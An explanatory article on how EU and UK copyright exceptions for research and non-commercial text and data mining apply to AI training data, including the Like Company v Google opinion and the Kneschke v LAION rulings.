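# Research and non-commercial exemptions for AI training data

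## How access to data can depend on who is asking

Many countries let universities, charities and public bodies use other people's works and records on easier terms than companies get. In the United Kingdom, a university group can copy thousands of journal articles for computer analysis without asking the publishers if it already has a subscription and the research is non-commercial. A drug company needs a licence to run the same analysis to develop a product. Similar privileges exist for personal data and health records.

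These exemptions now matter to developers of artificial intelligence (AI), who train models on very large collections of text, images and records. Most of the rules were written before chatbots and image generators became widely used. The UK introduced its copyright exemption in 2014, and the European Union followed in 2019.

### Why training involves copying

The model behind a chatbot is a mathematical function containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. For each passage in the training collection, software compares the model's prediction of each next word or word fragment with the one that follows, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct one more likely. A general-purpose model needs millions or billions of examples. Developers particularly want books, encyclopaedias and academic papers, which are edited, factually rich and varied in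 subject, and much of that material is under copyright.

Training of this kind requires many copies. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, a May 2025 report from the U.S. Copyright Office, describes how developers download works, move them between storage systems, convert them to other formats, and produce cleaned or filtered versions. Each step can infringe copyright unless the developer has a licence or a legal defence.

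Copyright protects an author's expression, not the facts or patterns in a work, but someone who wants only the patterns still has to copy the expression to get them. Text and data mining (TDM) is the automated analysis of digital text, images or data to extract patterns, trends and correlations. A TDM exception is a rule in copyright law that permits the necessary copying without the rightsholder's permission.

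A developer who wants health records needs the cooperation of whoever holds them, because hospitals do not post them on the web. Patients also have rights over how their data is used. Any use of a patient's record other than for that patient's care counts as secondary use.

### From collection to commercial service

*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a legal study of how generative AI is made, divides the process into eight stages, starting with the creation of the original works. Five stages matter most for the exemptions: collection, curation, training, the release of the weights, and the commercial service that customers use. One company can do all five, but often several organisations share them.

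Common Crawl, a non-profit, has collected more than 250 billion web pages over 17 years and gives them away. Raw web pages make poor training material, so someone has to curate them by removing duplicates, error messages and mislabelled or explicit content. LAION, a German non-profit, did this for images. It started with about 50 billion pairs of pictures and captions, discarded about 90% of them, and published links to the remaining pictures rather than the pictures themselves. Other curators combine existing collections. The Pile, a text dataset used to train several language models, draws on 22 sources, including an archive of nearly five million biomedical articles and 196,640 books from an unauthorised file-sharing site.

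Yet another organisation may do the training, and models are usually trained more than once. Meta trained its Llama 3 models and published the weights. Perplexity and Nvidia then trained those weights further to make their own models, Sonar and Nemotron. In spring 2025 users were downloading one version of Llama 3 more than six million times a month. A company can also keep its weights private and sell access over the internet, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Many British start-ups only adapt other organisations' models to narrow tasks, according to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The U.S. Copyright Office points out that talking about a model's "training" can obscure which data was used, for what purpose, and by whom.

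There is also a dispute over whether a company that passes on a model's weights is passing on copies of the training data. Google told the Office that a model contains no copy of its training data. Publishers and record companies pointed to models that reproduce articles and lyrics almost word for word. Meta cited a study in which one language model had memorised about 1% of its training data, which is still a lot of text because the dataset, the Pile, has over 200 million documents. If the weights contain no copies, a company that receives only the weights may never have copied the works, and their owners have much weaker grounds for complaint.

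### Four kinds of condition

A legislature that wants to open data to researchers but not to everyone can set conditions on who the user is, why they want the data, what access they already have, and what may happen to the results.

A status test depends on what kind of organisation the user is. The research exception in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019) covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums. A research organisation's primary goal must be scientific research, or education that includes research. It must also either be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that the state recognises. A university hospital that carries out research qualifies, but a laboratory inside an ordinary company does not, even if its work is academic.

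A purpose test depends on what the user will do with the data, regardless of who the user is. The British exception is a purpose test because it covers copying for non-commercial research and does not list eligible institutions. As worded, it does not cover a professor who mines articles to build a product for sale.

The British government's guidance, the Intellectual Property Office's *Exceptions to copyright* (2014), also limits the exception to people who "already have the right to read the work". A researcher may therefore mine a journal if their library subscribes to it, but must otherwise buy access first.

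The last kind of condition concerns access to research results. Under the EU directive, a body does not count as a research organisation if a company has decisive influence over it, for instance as a shareholder, and gets preferential access to its results. An institute that shows its results to its corporate owner six months before anyone else would not qualify. The rule does not stop that owner, or any other company, from using results that the institute has made available to everyone on equal terms.

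Legislatures combine these conditions. The EU research exception uses all four, and the British one relies mainly on purpose and access. The EU also has a general exception that companies can use unless rightsholders have reserved their rights.

### Why legislators favour non-commercial users

The UK Intellectual Property Office's *Exception for copying of works for use by text and data analytics* (2012) set out the economic case for changing the law before Parliament did so. Much of that case concerned the cost of asking permission, which the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, had estimated for one example. A public archive held 2,930 articles published since 2000 with "malaria" in the title, of which 1,112 were not open access. Those 1,112 had appeared in 187 journals from 75 publishers. If a newly qualified researcher took one hour per journal to find the right person and ask,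 the work would take 187 hours and cost £3,999 in salary, before any licence fee. Including every article that mentioned malaria anywhere in the text raised the figure to £18,630.

The second argument, that the research itself had public value, rested on illustrations. Researchers had already used data mining to find unknown connections between illnesses and to identify genes linked to osteoporosis. Jisc, which provides digital services to British universities, calculated that a 2% gain in academics' productivity would be worth between £123.5 million and £156.8 million a year, but this is not evidence that the exception would produce such a gain. The Intellectual Property Office entered £0 for both costs and benefits in the formal summary because it had no data to estimate either.

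Both arguments also apply to commercial users, though. A company has to write to the same 75 publishers, and a malaria drug is useful whoever finds it. Jisc also gave a reason to treat the two groups differently, based on who pays for research. The world spent an estimated £175 billion on producing, publishing and reading research, of which £115.8 billion went on doing the research and only £6.4 billion on publishing and distributing it. Taxpayers, charities and the researchers themselves bore most of the total, so Jisc thought it fair that society should get full use of the product.

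Competition with the original market is a clearer reason to treat researchers and companies differently. A scholar who counts gene names in ten thousand papers does not sell a rival journal, and publishers can go on charging companies for commercial mining. The European Union relied on this reasoning when it described the potential harm to rightsholders as "minimal" and told member states not to provide compensation. British officials explicitly assumed that nobody would abuse the exception to develop substitutes for the originals.

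Both judgements date from before generative AI. A model trained on photographs can produce photographs, whether a university or a company trained it. The UK Government addressed this point in March 2026, when one of the options it described was an exception for science and research that would exclude models whose output competes with the works they were trained on. Such a rule would depend much more on what the model produces than on the user's legal form.

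For health records, the argument for favouring public bodies is about patients' trust. Patients tell doctors private things in order to get treated. If they suspect that the hospital passes this information to companies for profit, some may withhold information or refuse to let anyone reuse their records, which would also harm research by public bodies. A legislator who believes this has a reason to favour public bodies even where a company would do better science. But the argument depends on a prediction about how patients behave, and it supports limits on how records are used at least as strongly as limits on who uses them.

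### The case for equal treatment

Opponents of treating users differently argue that knowledge is equally useful whoever produces it. The European Alliance for Research Excellence (EARE), an advocacy group founded by companies and researchers, pressed for a broad data mining exception in EU law. Its *Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2023) repeats the group's motto that data should be "as open as possible, and as closed as necessary". *The New Copyright Directive* (2019), on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, recounts that the European Commission's first draft covered only non-commercial research organisations and heritage institutions. The general exception was added during the negotiations. In Britain, the BioIndustry Association, which represents life-science businesses, argued that anyone who has lawfully acquired information should have the same right to analyse it by machine as by eye.

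Firms also do a good deal of the research, including in AI. Researchers affiliated with Facebook developed retrieval-augmented generation, a now common technique in which a model looks up documents before it answers. Researchers at Google showed in 2022 that developers had been training large language models on too little data. Even the Digital Media Licensing Association, a trade body on the rightsholders' side, told the U.S. Copyright Office that for-profit technology companies fund much research.

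The Office thought an organisation's status was a poor guide to what it does. In its view, a company that trains a model to test a new method, publishes a paper and gives the weights away may well not be engaged in commercial activity if any link to profit is remote. It would, however, consider a non-profit's sale of subscriptions to its dataset commercial.

These objections are strong against a status test but weaker against a purpose test, under which the company's experiment could qualify and the non-profit's subscriptions would not. One argument against treating all users equally is that companies are the customers who can pay for licences, so an exception that covers them removes income that a research exception would preserve. The UK Government expected a broad exception for all users to reduce licensing opportunities more than any other option it considered. The main disagreement is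 whether that loss outweighs the benefit of faster research by firms, and the British figures from 2012, several of which are zero, do not settle it.

### When the benefit arises somewhere else

Both tests have a further weakness, which is that one organisation can copy works under the exception and another can later profit from the result. Suppose that a university laboratory copies ten million captioned photographs under a research exception, filters them, trains an image model and publishes the weights so that others can check its findings. A start-up downloads the weights, adapts them and sells subscriptions to an image generator. The laboratory met every condition when it copied the photographs, and the start-up never needed the exception because it copied none of them.

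The laboratory and the start-up may both have acted in good faith. Or they may have planned it, with the start-up paying the laboratory to do the copying, an arrangement critics call data laundering. To tell the two cases apart, the U.S. Copyright Office would look at the financial relationships between the parties. Because of links like these, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann argue in *The Files are in the Computer* (2024) that a complete infringement analysis has to cover the whole supply chain, since one participant's decision can change the copyright liability of another far along the chain.

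Two proposals to the British consultation would let research go ahead and require licences later. RELX, a journal publisher and data company, wanted guidance stating that anyone who commercialises a model trained under the non-commercial exception must first license the works from their owners. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, proposed leaving research and development free until a product enters the market, and requiring licences and transparency from then on. Under both proposals, someone would need to know which works went into the model, perhaps years after they were copied. UK law does not currently require developers to publish that information.

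## Text and data mining for research under EU and UK copyright law

The EU's research exception depends mainly on what kind of organisation the user is, and the UK's on whether the research is non-commercial. The EU rules come from Directive 2019/790, which member states had to turn into national law by June 2021. The directive's articles are binding. Its numbered recitals, which come before the articles, explain what the legislators meant, and courts use them to interpret the articles but not to override them.

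### Which bodies count as research organisations

Under Article 2(1), a research body does not have to be non-profit if the state recognises its public-interest mission. Recital 12 gives public funding and public contracts as signs of such a mission, so, as worded, the definition could cover a privately owned institute that has a state research contract and pays dividends to its shareholders.

Under the European Union's definition, a company with decisive influence over a research organisation "cannot" enjoy preferential access to its results. The rule therefore covers access the company could get, even if it has never had it. For example, if a car manufacturer owns most of a battery research institute but has never asked to see results early, the institute would still be wise to adopt a written rule denying the manufacturer early access before relying on the exception.

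Company funding does not by itself exclude a body from the definition of a research organisation. It is harder to say whether a company has decisive influence when it holds no shares or board seat but supplies 95% of the budget and could close the institute by withdrawing. Recital 12's examples of decisive influence are formal positions, shareholder and member, which favours the institute, but the directive sets no threshold.

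Under Recital 11, a research organisation can still use the exception when it works with a private partner, and it may rely on the partner to carry out the mining, including with the partner's own tools. A university could therefore have a cloud computing company run the analysis. The company does not become a beneficiary, though, so it could not rely on the research exception to keep the copies and train its own product.

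The recital leaves a gap on access to results. Article 2(1) rules out preferential access only for a company that has decisive influence over the research organisation. On that wording, a partner without such influence can negotiate to see a project's results a year before anyone else, and the university still qualifies as a research organisation.

### The research exception

Article 3 requires every member state to let research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works for TDM for scientific research, provided they have lawful access. It applies to copyright, the EU's separate database right, and press publishers' right over the online use of their articles. The Kluwer Copyright Blog explains that lawful access can come from a subscription or an open-access licence, and that it includes anything freely available online. Institutions may keep their copies, stored securely,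 for further research or so that others can verify their findings.

Rightsholders cannot opt out of Article 3. They also cannot override it by contract, because Article 7 makes any conflicting term unenforceable. A university can therefore ignore a clause against mining in a journal subscription. The *Statement on TDM Exception* (2026) from ALLEA, the federation of European science academies, treats this protection as the reason researchers can use the exception in practice.

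However, the right covers only making copies, not distributing them, so a university that has assembled a million articles cannot post them online for others to use. Stephen Wyber of Knowledge Rights 21, which campaigns on copyright for libraries and researchers, complains in *Choose Europe* (2026) that there is usually no guarantee that researchers can share their mining data, or even their results. Technical locks are another obstacle. Researchers can ask a court or public authority to have a lock removed, but according to Wyber few do, and most give up and study a smaller collection.

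Article 3 requires the mining to serve "scientific research" and does not use the word "non-commercial". Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Mission without definition no more* traces special treatment for research back to a 1992 directive on rental and lending and finds little formal definition of the term in EU legislation, although the European Commission has now proposed one for data protection law. On the text alone, a university laboratory that mines chemistry papers in the hope of patenting a drug is still doing scientific research.

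### The general exception and its opt-out

Anyone may rely on Article 4, for any purpose. A company may copy lawfully accessible works for TDM and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. The exception does not apply if the rightsholder has expressly reserved the use in an appropriate manner, which for online content means in machine-readable form. Hannes Snellman's *Text and data mining for AI training*, a law firm's commentary, gives metadata and a website's terms and conditions as examples. Many sites use robots.txt, a file listing the pages that automated visitors should not access.

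Article 7 does not override contract terms that restrict mining under Article 4, so a publisher can sell a company a subscription with an enforceable ban on mining.

The general exception in Article 4 covers the copying of computer programs, but the research exception in Article 3 does not. A university that wants to train a model on source code therefore has to rely on Article 4 or on the software's licence, and an opt-out binds it as it would a company.

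### Where "non-commercial" comes in

Germany implemented Article 3 as section 60d of its Copyright Act, which a Hamburg court applied to LAION's image dataset in 2024. A research organisation can qualify under section 60d by pursuing non-commercial purposes, by reinvesting all its profits in research, or by acting in the public interest under a state-recognised mandate. A university with such a mandate therefore does not also have to show that each project is non-commercial.

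The German law sets a stricter condition for individual researchers and for sharing copies. Individual researchers, whom Article 3 does not list, qualify only if they pursue no commercial purpose. Only users with non-commercial purposes may share copies, either with a limited group for joint research or with outsiders who check the quality of the work, and they must end that access when the task is complete. Some research organisations with commercial purposes may therefore copy works but not pass the copies to their collaborators.

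The UK left the EU before the 2021 deadline and did not adopt the directive, so it still relies on its 2014 exception, section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. The copying must be solely for non-commercial research, and the copy must carry an acknowledgement of the source unless that is impractical. As in Article 3, an opt-out has no effect and a contract term that forbids the copying is unenforceable.

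The word "sole" makes this test hard to meet, because a scientist who wants both to publish a finding and to develop it into a product for a sponsor has two purposes, one of them commercial. The European rule has no comparable requirement for universities.

Section 29A also limits what can be done with the copies. Giving a copy to anyone else or using it for another purpose infringes copyright unless the owner agrees. A British university therefore cannot give its collection of articles to a spin-out company or, on the section's wording, even to another university with the same subscriptions. If someone sells a copy or offers it for sale, the law treats it as an infringing copy for that dealing. These limits apply to a trained model only if its weights contain copies of the works, which is disputed.

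### Three users and one website

Suppose a publisher's website holds 40,000 technical articles on battery chemistry. Anyone can read them without logging in, but the robots.txt file and the terms of use forbid TDM. Three organisations each want to download the articles and train a model that predicts which materials will make longer-lasting batteries. A university and a company-funded non-profit plan to publish what they find, while a start-up plans to sell access to its model.

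| | Article 3 (EU) | Article 4 (EU) | Section 29A (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | Allowed | Blocked by the opt-out | Allowed if the research is non-commercial |
| Start-up | Not a research organisation | Blocked by the opt-out | Not allowed, because the purpose is commercial |
| Company-funded non-profit | Allowed, unless the company has decisive influence and could get preferential access | Blocked by the opt-out | Allowed if the research is non-commercial |

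The non-profit institute's position in the EU depends on its constitution and its contract with the funder, which in the UK matter only as evidence of purpose. Section 29A can still apply when the funder appoints the whole board, provided the institute studies batteries purely to publish. If the funder has no control but has commissioned the work to improve its own battery, the institute may well qualify under Article 3, but section 29A does not apply.

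Suppose the university decides halfway through to develop a battery with a manufacturer. In the EU, it is still a research organisation doing research. In the UK, the original copying remains lawful if its purpose at the time was non-commercial, but using the stored articles for the new project would infringe copyright.

If the publisher removes its opt-out, all three can mine the site in the EU under Article 4, including the start-up. Nothing changes in the UK, where the start-up still needs a licence.

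### The Advocate General's opinion in Like Company v Google

This comparison assumes that training an AI model counts as text and data mining. That question came up in November 2026 at the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, in its first generative AI case, which is still pending.

The claimant, Like Company, runs Hungarian web portals. In July 2023, one of them reported that a singer wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user later asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, to summarise the article. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Gemini described a special pool and gave its dimensions, none of which was in the article. Like Company sued over the chatbot's answers and the alleged use of its articles in training, and a Budapest court referred four questions to the Court of Justice, two of which concerned training.

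On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an independent adviser to the Court of Justice of the European Union, advised the judges to reject both training questions as hypothetical, because nobody had shown that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. In any case, in his view, training is not an "online use" of a press publication, the only kind of use that the press publishers' right covers. The Court's press release in Spanish, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), outlines his proposed answers.

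He still answered the questions for completeness, and concluded that Article 4 generally permits training on protected works. He reasoned that training involves acts of reproduction and therefore needs an exception, and that the text, context and purpose of the TDM exception are all relevant to whether it applies. He found no reason to read the exception more narrowly because of the "three-step test" in international copyright treaties, which requires an exception to cover only certain special cases, not to conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and not to prejudice rightsholders unreasonably.

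Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, sets out the limits of this permission. A developer may not collect works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, or break technical protections, and must respect opt-outs. Szpunar accepted robots.txt as a valid way of opting out, and thought a statement in a site's terms of use could also be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. For rightsholders who want to check whether a developer has complied, he pointed to the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of large models to publish a summary of their training data.

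Szpunar's views on Article 4 and training, including the conditions on access and opt-outs, may be provisional. They all belong to the hypothetical part of *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), where he warned that he would "sometimes express a provisional view only" and might refine it in later cases. The warning does not cover his advice on the chatbot's answers, in which he found that retrieving an article and repeating its wording too closely can infringe publishers' rights.

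The opinion does not bind the judges, who have begun deliberating but have not set a date for judgment. If they follow his main advice and declare the training questions inadmissible, they will probably not rule on training. His view would then be influential but untested, and another case would have to settle the question.

Others read the law more narrowly. *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don’t allow all unlicensed AI* (2025), a post on the intellectual property blog IPKat, argues that TDM exceptions do not cover every kind of AI development. It treats the steps of the three-step test as cumulative and applied in order, so passing a later step cannot make up for failing an earlier one. *Training Data, Market Dilution, and the Elephant in the Room*, on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, describes the test as "conspicuously underexplored" in the debate and argues that lawyers should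 apply it rigorously.

Szpunar is more convincing on the wording, since the directive defines TDM broadly enough to include training. His argument on the three-step test is less certain, because what counts as normal exploitation can change. If publishers routinely sell licences for AI training, it becomes easier to argue that unlicensed training takes away a normal source of income. That argument is partly circular, however, because developers have less reason to buy licences if the law already lets them train for free.

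### What the research privilege adds

If Szpunar is right, companies can already train on works whose owners have not opted out, so being a research organisation adds little for those works. Research status matters mainly for works whose owners have opted out and for works supplied under contracts that ban mining. It also gives universities a stronger legal basis for keeping their copies afterwards.

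That could still be a lot of material, and the amount may be growing. Cornelißen reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to honour a common robots.txt signal against AI training. As opting out becomes easier, there are more works that only research organisations may mine without a licence. Publishers who opt out are also likely to be those who think their archives are worth paying for. Companies that want these archives have a stronger reason to look for a university partner, so better opt-outs could make it more tempting to use research bodies for data laundering.

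The same opt-outs can hurt researchers. Article 3 lets a university ignore a robots.txt file but not bypass a paywall, and a site that blocks all automated visitors may shut out a university's crawler along with a company's. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *European Copyright Society opinion on copyright and generative AI* (2025) reports that the society, a group of copyright academics, singled out the effect of opt-outs on the sources available for research as deserving attention, and also raised the commercial use of models trained for scientific research. The directive has no explicit rule on what may later be done with such models.

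The dispute over whether training counts as TDM also affects universities, because Articles 3 and 4 use the same definition of TDM. If the Court of Justice decided that training a generative model is not TDM, training would fall outside both the Article 3 exception that universities use and the Article 4 exception that companies use. Rightsholders who want to stop commercial training without restricting academic research would do better to rely on the three-step test, because judges could apply it differently to the two exceptions.

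### Britain keeps its narrow exception

The British government considered moving closer to the EU model but later backed away. In December 2024 it opened a consultation with four options, from leaving the law unchanged to requiring licences in every case. It preferred a broad exception with an opt-out, similar to Article 4 but with added transparency measures.

Most of the 11,520 responses came from rightsholders and the creative industries, and many repeated or built on template letters, so they show how strongly those groups felt rather than what the public as a whole thinks. According to the UK Government, creative businesses feared that AI would learn from their work without payment and then compete directly with it, and they thought opting out would be impractical. Some respondents from AI and research objected that the proposal would still be more restrictive than the law in other countries,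 and so would not make Britain competitive.

In March 2026 the UK government announced that it no longer preferred a broad exception with an opt-out. It called the evidence on how copyright affects AI development "limited and uncertain" and promised not to change the law until it was confident that reform would work. It recorded the view that exceptions could help universities and scientists use AI, and it left open a narrower exception for science and research as one of the alternatives.

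For now, section 29A remains the only UK exception written for data mining. A start-up training a model in Manchester needs a licence to use a public website that a rival in Munich could use for free, unless the owner has opted out. The start-up could also train its model abroad, which the government acknowledges developers often do.

### The dispute over the commercial restriction

The European Commission has also been consulting on copyright in 2026, and campaigners have taken up the question of whether the EU should have a single research exception. *Key Issues* (2026), which the open-licence non-profit Creative Commons drew up for the consultation in October, calls for a broad exception that would be mandatory in every member state. Contracts and technical locks could not override it, and it would have "no commercial restriction", so that universities could work with companies.

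The non-commercial restriction comes from a 2001 EU directive rather than from Article 3. That directive allows member states to permit other uses for scientific research to the extent that a non-commercial purpose justifies them. This matters because a research project involves more than mining. A university and a drug company might lawfully mine a collection together under Article 3, but sharing the underlying articles with each other would fall under the 2001 directive, which each country has applied in its own way.

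Wyber argues that Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United States all allow mining with industry partners, which brings extra resources to research institutions. In Europe, he says, researchers must buy an additional licence for material they can already read, and one may not be available. His claim that the EU and the UK exclude commercial partners is too strong for the EU, given recital 11. It is closer to the truth for the UK, where a partner's commercial aim can take the whole project outside section 29A.

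Creative Commons also wants Article 3 to let researchers publish their mining datasets so that others can reproduce their results. Reproducibility is a good reason, since the current ban on distribution makes it hard to check work that depends on copyrighted material. But this change could have larger consequences, because companies could download the datasets too. An opt-out would still bind those companies, but only if the dataset recorded which works had one. Creative Commons says there is no agreed standard for opt-outs and proposes an EU registry.

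Rightsholders want a restriction to protect their income from licensing to companies. The UK Government found that this market is growing, although few deals are public. If a company can avoid a licence by adding a university to the project, publishers lose the fee and the public may get little in return.

Most of the objections in the British consultation were to an exception open to everyone. They apply to a research partnership mainly when the company gets something it can sell. If a university uses a manufacturer's computers to mine battery papers and publishes everything it produces, the project does publishers little harm, but a ban on commercial purposes could still stop it. If the manufacturer gets the only copy of the model, publishers have a real complaint. In the EU, neither Article 3 nor the definition of a research organisation clearly addresses that complaint unless the manufacturer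 also controls the university.

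## Kneschke v LAION: when a non-profit's dataset serves companies

In September 2024, the Hamburg Regional Court became the first German court to apply these rules to AI training data. It dismissed a photographer's claim against LAION, the non-profit that publishes links to captioned pictures, even though companies could use the same links. A Dutch case note, *Kneschke/LAION* (2025), calls the ruling Europe's first judgment on the directive's two text and data mining exceptions. The Hamburg Higher Regional Court upheld the result in December 2025, and the photographer has appealed again.

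### One photograph among 5.85 billion

LAION's founders set up the association on 7 July 2021 and built the dataset, LAION-5B, in the second half of that year. They started from web addresses and picture descriptions that Common Crawl had collected. LAION downloaded each picture and ran software that compared it with its description. It discarded the pairs that did not match well enough and entered the addresses and descriptions of the rest in a table. The table has 5.85 billion entries, and anyone can download it for free.

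One of the pictures was by Robert Kneschke, a professional photographer who offered licences through a stock photo agency. LAION had downloaded the watermarked preview from the agency's website, whose terms of use banned access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". Kneschke asked the court to stop LAION from copying the photograph for AI training datasets, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

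According to the Regional Court's judgment, LG Hamburg (2024), LAION admitted making a copy, but the parties disagreed about whether it had later deleted the file. LAION therefore needed a copyright exception. The court rejected the exception for temporary copies because LAION had downloaded the pictures deliberately and programmed any deletion itself. That left Germany's two TDM exceptions, section 60d for research and section 44b for everyone.

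### Is making a dataset research?

Kneschke argued that LAION's statutes mentioned only promoting research, and that it was unclear what was scientific about compiling a dataset for others to use. The Regional Court defined scientific research as the methodical and systematic pursuit of new knowledge. The judges reasoned that because pursuing knowledge is enough, research includes preparatory work such as gathering data for later analysis, even if that analysis does not succeed.

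LAION had other evidence that it did research. It had published a paper about the dataset in September 2022, which other academic works had cited 1,403 times by April 2024, and it said that it also trained its own models. The court found it enough that LAION had published the dataset free of charge, making it available to researchers working on neural networks, so it did not need to decide whether LAION trained models. The judges added that work done by a company can also count as research, even though section 60d gives the company no privilege.

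The Higher Regional Court agreed and described the work in more detail. According to its press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 2025), building the dataset was a methodical and verifiable process aimed at gaining knowledge later, and the judges classed it as applied research. LAION is neither a university nor a research institute, but section 60d also covers any "other institution" that conducts scientific research. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge reports that the court put LAION in that category.

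The courts are right that much of science consists of collecting material for others to analyse. But the Regional Court inferred the research aim from free publication, and that reasoning is hard to limit. Any dataset published online for free is available to researchers, so an enthusiast's collection of scraped song lyrics might qualify too. The appeal court's requirement that the process be verifiable is a better limit, since it could exclude a collector who publishes files without explaining how they were selected. Ostendorff (2025), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Urheberrecht*, examines whether open training datasets fall within section 60d and proposes new rules, including compensation.

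### Does free release show a non-commercial purpose?

LAION qualified under section 60d because it pursued non-commercial purposes. The Regional Court looked only at the activity in dispute and treated the institution's organisation and funding as irrelevant. For the court, it was enough that LAION gave the dataset away and that nothing suggested it was also using the work to develop a commercial product of its own.

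Some of LAION's members had paid jobs at AI companies. LAION said they volunteered for the association and had to earn a living elsewhere. The court held that a member's outside job did not make the employer's business LAION's own.

Companies' use of the dataset did not matter either. Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION* gives the example of Stability AI, which used LAION's data for its image generator, Stable Diffusion. The appeal court considered how LAION publishes its work. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), an English version of a press release from Germany's highest civil court, summarises the appeal court's reasoning that an open-source approach makes results available to everyone, which necessarily includes commercial providers.

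Free release is good evidence that the publisher is not selling anything, but weaker evidence of why the work was done. If a company paid an association a million dollars to build a dataset the company needed for a product, and the association then put it online for free, the association's purpose would be non-commercial on the Regional Court's reasoning, because it charges nobody for the data and has no product of its own.

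### The evidence of company influence

Kneschke could still defeat the exception by showing that one company had both decisive influence over LAION and preferential access to its results. The Regional Court read the wording of section 60d as putting the burden of proof on him. The published judgment leaves out the names of the companies he relied on.

Kneschke's evidence of outside influence on LAION concerned a company whose founder had said in an interview that the company financed the dataset. One of LAION's co-founders was the company's "Head of Machine Learning Operations", and another LAION member was a research scientist there. LAION denied receiving money from the company. It admitted that the company had lent it computing resources during its start-up phase, but said that another organisation had done so too. It also said that neither the company nor any of the company's legal representatives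 was a member of LAION.

Two of LAION's members worked for the same company, but the judges decided that this did not prove the company had decisive influence over LAION's research. They also noted that Kneschke had not alleged that the company got preferential access, only that it trained a service on the dataset, which anyone could have done.

Kneschke's evidence of early access concerned a different company. Eight days before the hearing in July 2024, he submitted a chat from 28 September 2021 about an earlier, smaller dataset. According to Kneschke, a LAION co-founder had urged colleagues to hurry because LAION had received $5,000 from a donor linked to a commercial AI provider. He said the donor was to get the data even if LAION could not yet release it publicly.

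LAION did not dispute that the chat was real. The court did not decide whether the chat meant what Kneschke said, or whether a promise of early access would be enough when he had not claimed that LAION kept it. In the court's view, neither question mattered because nothing indicated that the donor's company had decisive influence over LAION. The staff links were with other companies.

Kneschke had some evidence that one company had influence and some evidence that another had early access. The court could not combine the two, because under the wording of the law the same company must have both. Whether a promise of access counts could still matter in another case, because the directive also covers access that a controlling company could get, while the court described the German rule as applying to a company that already has access.

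The appeal court also found that no private company had decisive influence over LAION. According to Grünecker's *AI and Copyright* (2025), a law firm's commentary, this is why LAION could still rely on the exception even though commercial providers used the dataset.

The burden of proof makes the rule difficult for outsiders to enforce, because most evidence of influence is in funding agreements, board minutes and private messages held by the research organisation and its sponsors. Kneschke's evidence was a press interview, two job titles and one chat. But reversing the burden would require a small association to prove the absence of influence whenever somebody sued it. A duty to publish the names of major funders, and any terms on access, would give claimants some evidence while placing a smaller burden on research organisations.

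### Control and benefit are different things

The larger objection is that a company can benefit without control. A company that wants a large set of well-captioned pictures could build one itself, but it would have to honour every valid opt-out. Or it could lend computers to an association that already plans to build such a dataset, then download it when the association releases it to everyone. It would need neither a seat on the board nor early access to the data.

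The appeal court's point about open release is the best reply. If everyone receives the same data on the same day, the sponsor has no advantage over its rivals. The rule on preferential access is meant to stop a company from using a research organisation as its private supplier, and a public download is close to the opposite of that. A rule that punished LAION because companies used its data would also encourage researchers to keep their datasets private, making their work harder to check.

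This reply addresses a rival company's objection better than a photographer's. Kneschke could lose more licence fees if a hundred companies can use the dataset on equal terms than if only one can. Equal access also does not mean equal use, because most university laboratories lack the computing power to download nearly six billion pictures and train a model on them.

The photographer is in a less bad position because LAION-5B contains only links to the pictures. A company that trains on it has to download the pictures itself and needs its own legal basis for doing so. The company still gets valuable sorting from LAION, which has already discarded image-text pairs that do not match. A dataset that included the photographs would give the company far more, and a finished model might too, so the Hamburg judgments are weak support for passing either on.

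Kneschke also argued that AI training harms the market for photographs, because image generators compete with photographers. The Regional Court replied that he was treating three separate steps as one: making a dataset, training a model on it, and using the model to produce pictures. When LAION made the dataset, nobody could say how well the training would work or what a future model would produce. The judges thought the general possibility of competition was too uncertain a basis for deciding whether making the dataset was legal. If that possibility were enough, they said, the law would have to forbid text and data mining altogether, since nobody can ever rule it out.

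That reasoning gives researchers legal certainty, but it gives little weight to the harm at the time of collection, so a photographer must wait and sue whoever trains or sells the model. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue instead for looking at the whole supply chain. The court's approach makes sense when the collector does not know who will use the data, but it is less convincing if a sponsor has already explained what it intends to build.

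Photographers receive no payment for uses that the exception covers. According to heise's *AI Training*, the appeal court attributed this to the legislature's decision not to require it. A court therefore cannot order a fee, even if it finds the exception too generous to companies.

### The general exception and the 2021 opt-out

The appeal court also had a reason for dismissing the claim that didn't depend on research. It held that LAION could rely on section 44b, the general exception. Checking whether a picture matches its caption is an automated analysis that produces information, so it counts as text and data mining. A company that made the same checks in 2021 could have used this exception too.

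The obstacle was the agency's ban on bots. Both courts were willing to let Kneschke rely on this ban as an opt-out, since he had used the agency to market his pictures. They disagreed about whether it was machine-readable, as the law requires of opt-outs for online works.

The Regional Court was inclined to think that a ban written in ordinary language was machine-readable, although it did not have to decide. It noted that LAION's own software had to process the content of picture descriptions, which suggested that software able to understand the ban existed in 2021. The judges also saw a contradiction in letting developers build ever better text-reading models while excusing them from using such models to read opt-outs.

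The appeal court required a notice that a machine could interpret, and held that Kneschke had not shown that the notice in this case met that standard in the second half of 2021. *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*, a case summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains that the ban was written in ordinary language under the heading "Usage" and did not mention text and data mining. Software would have had to infer from the wording that the ban covered mining, and the court found that the technology to do this did not exist at the time.

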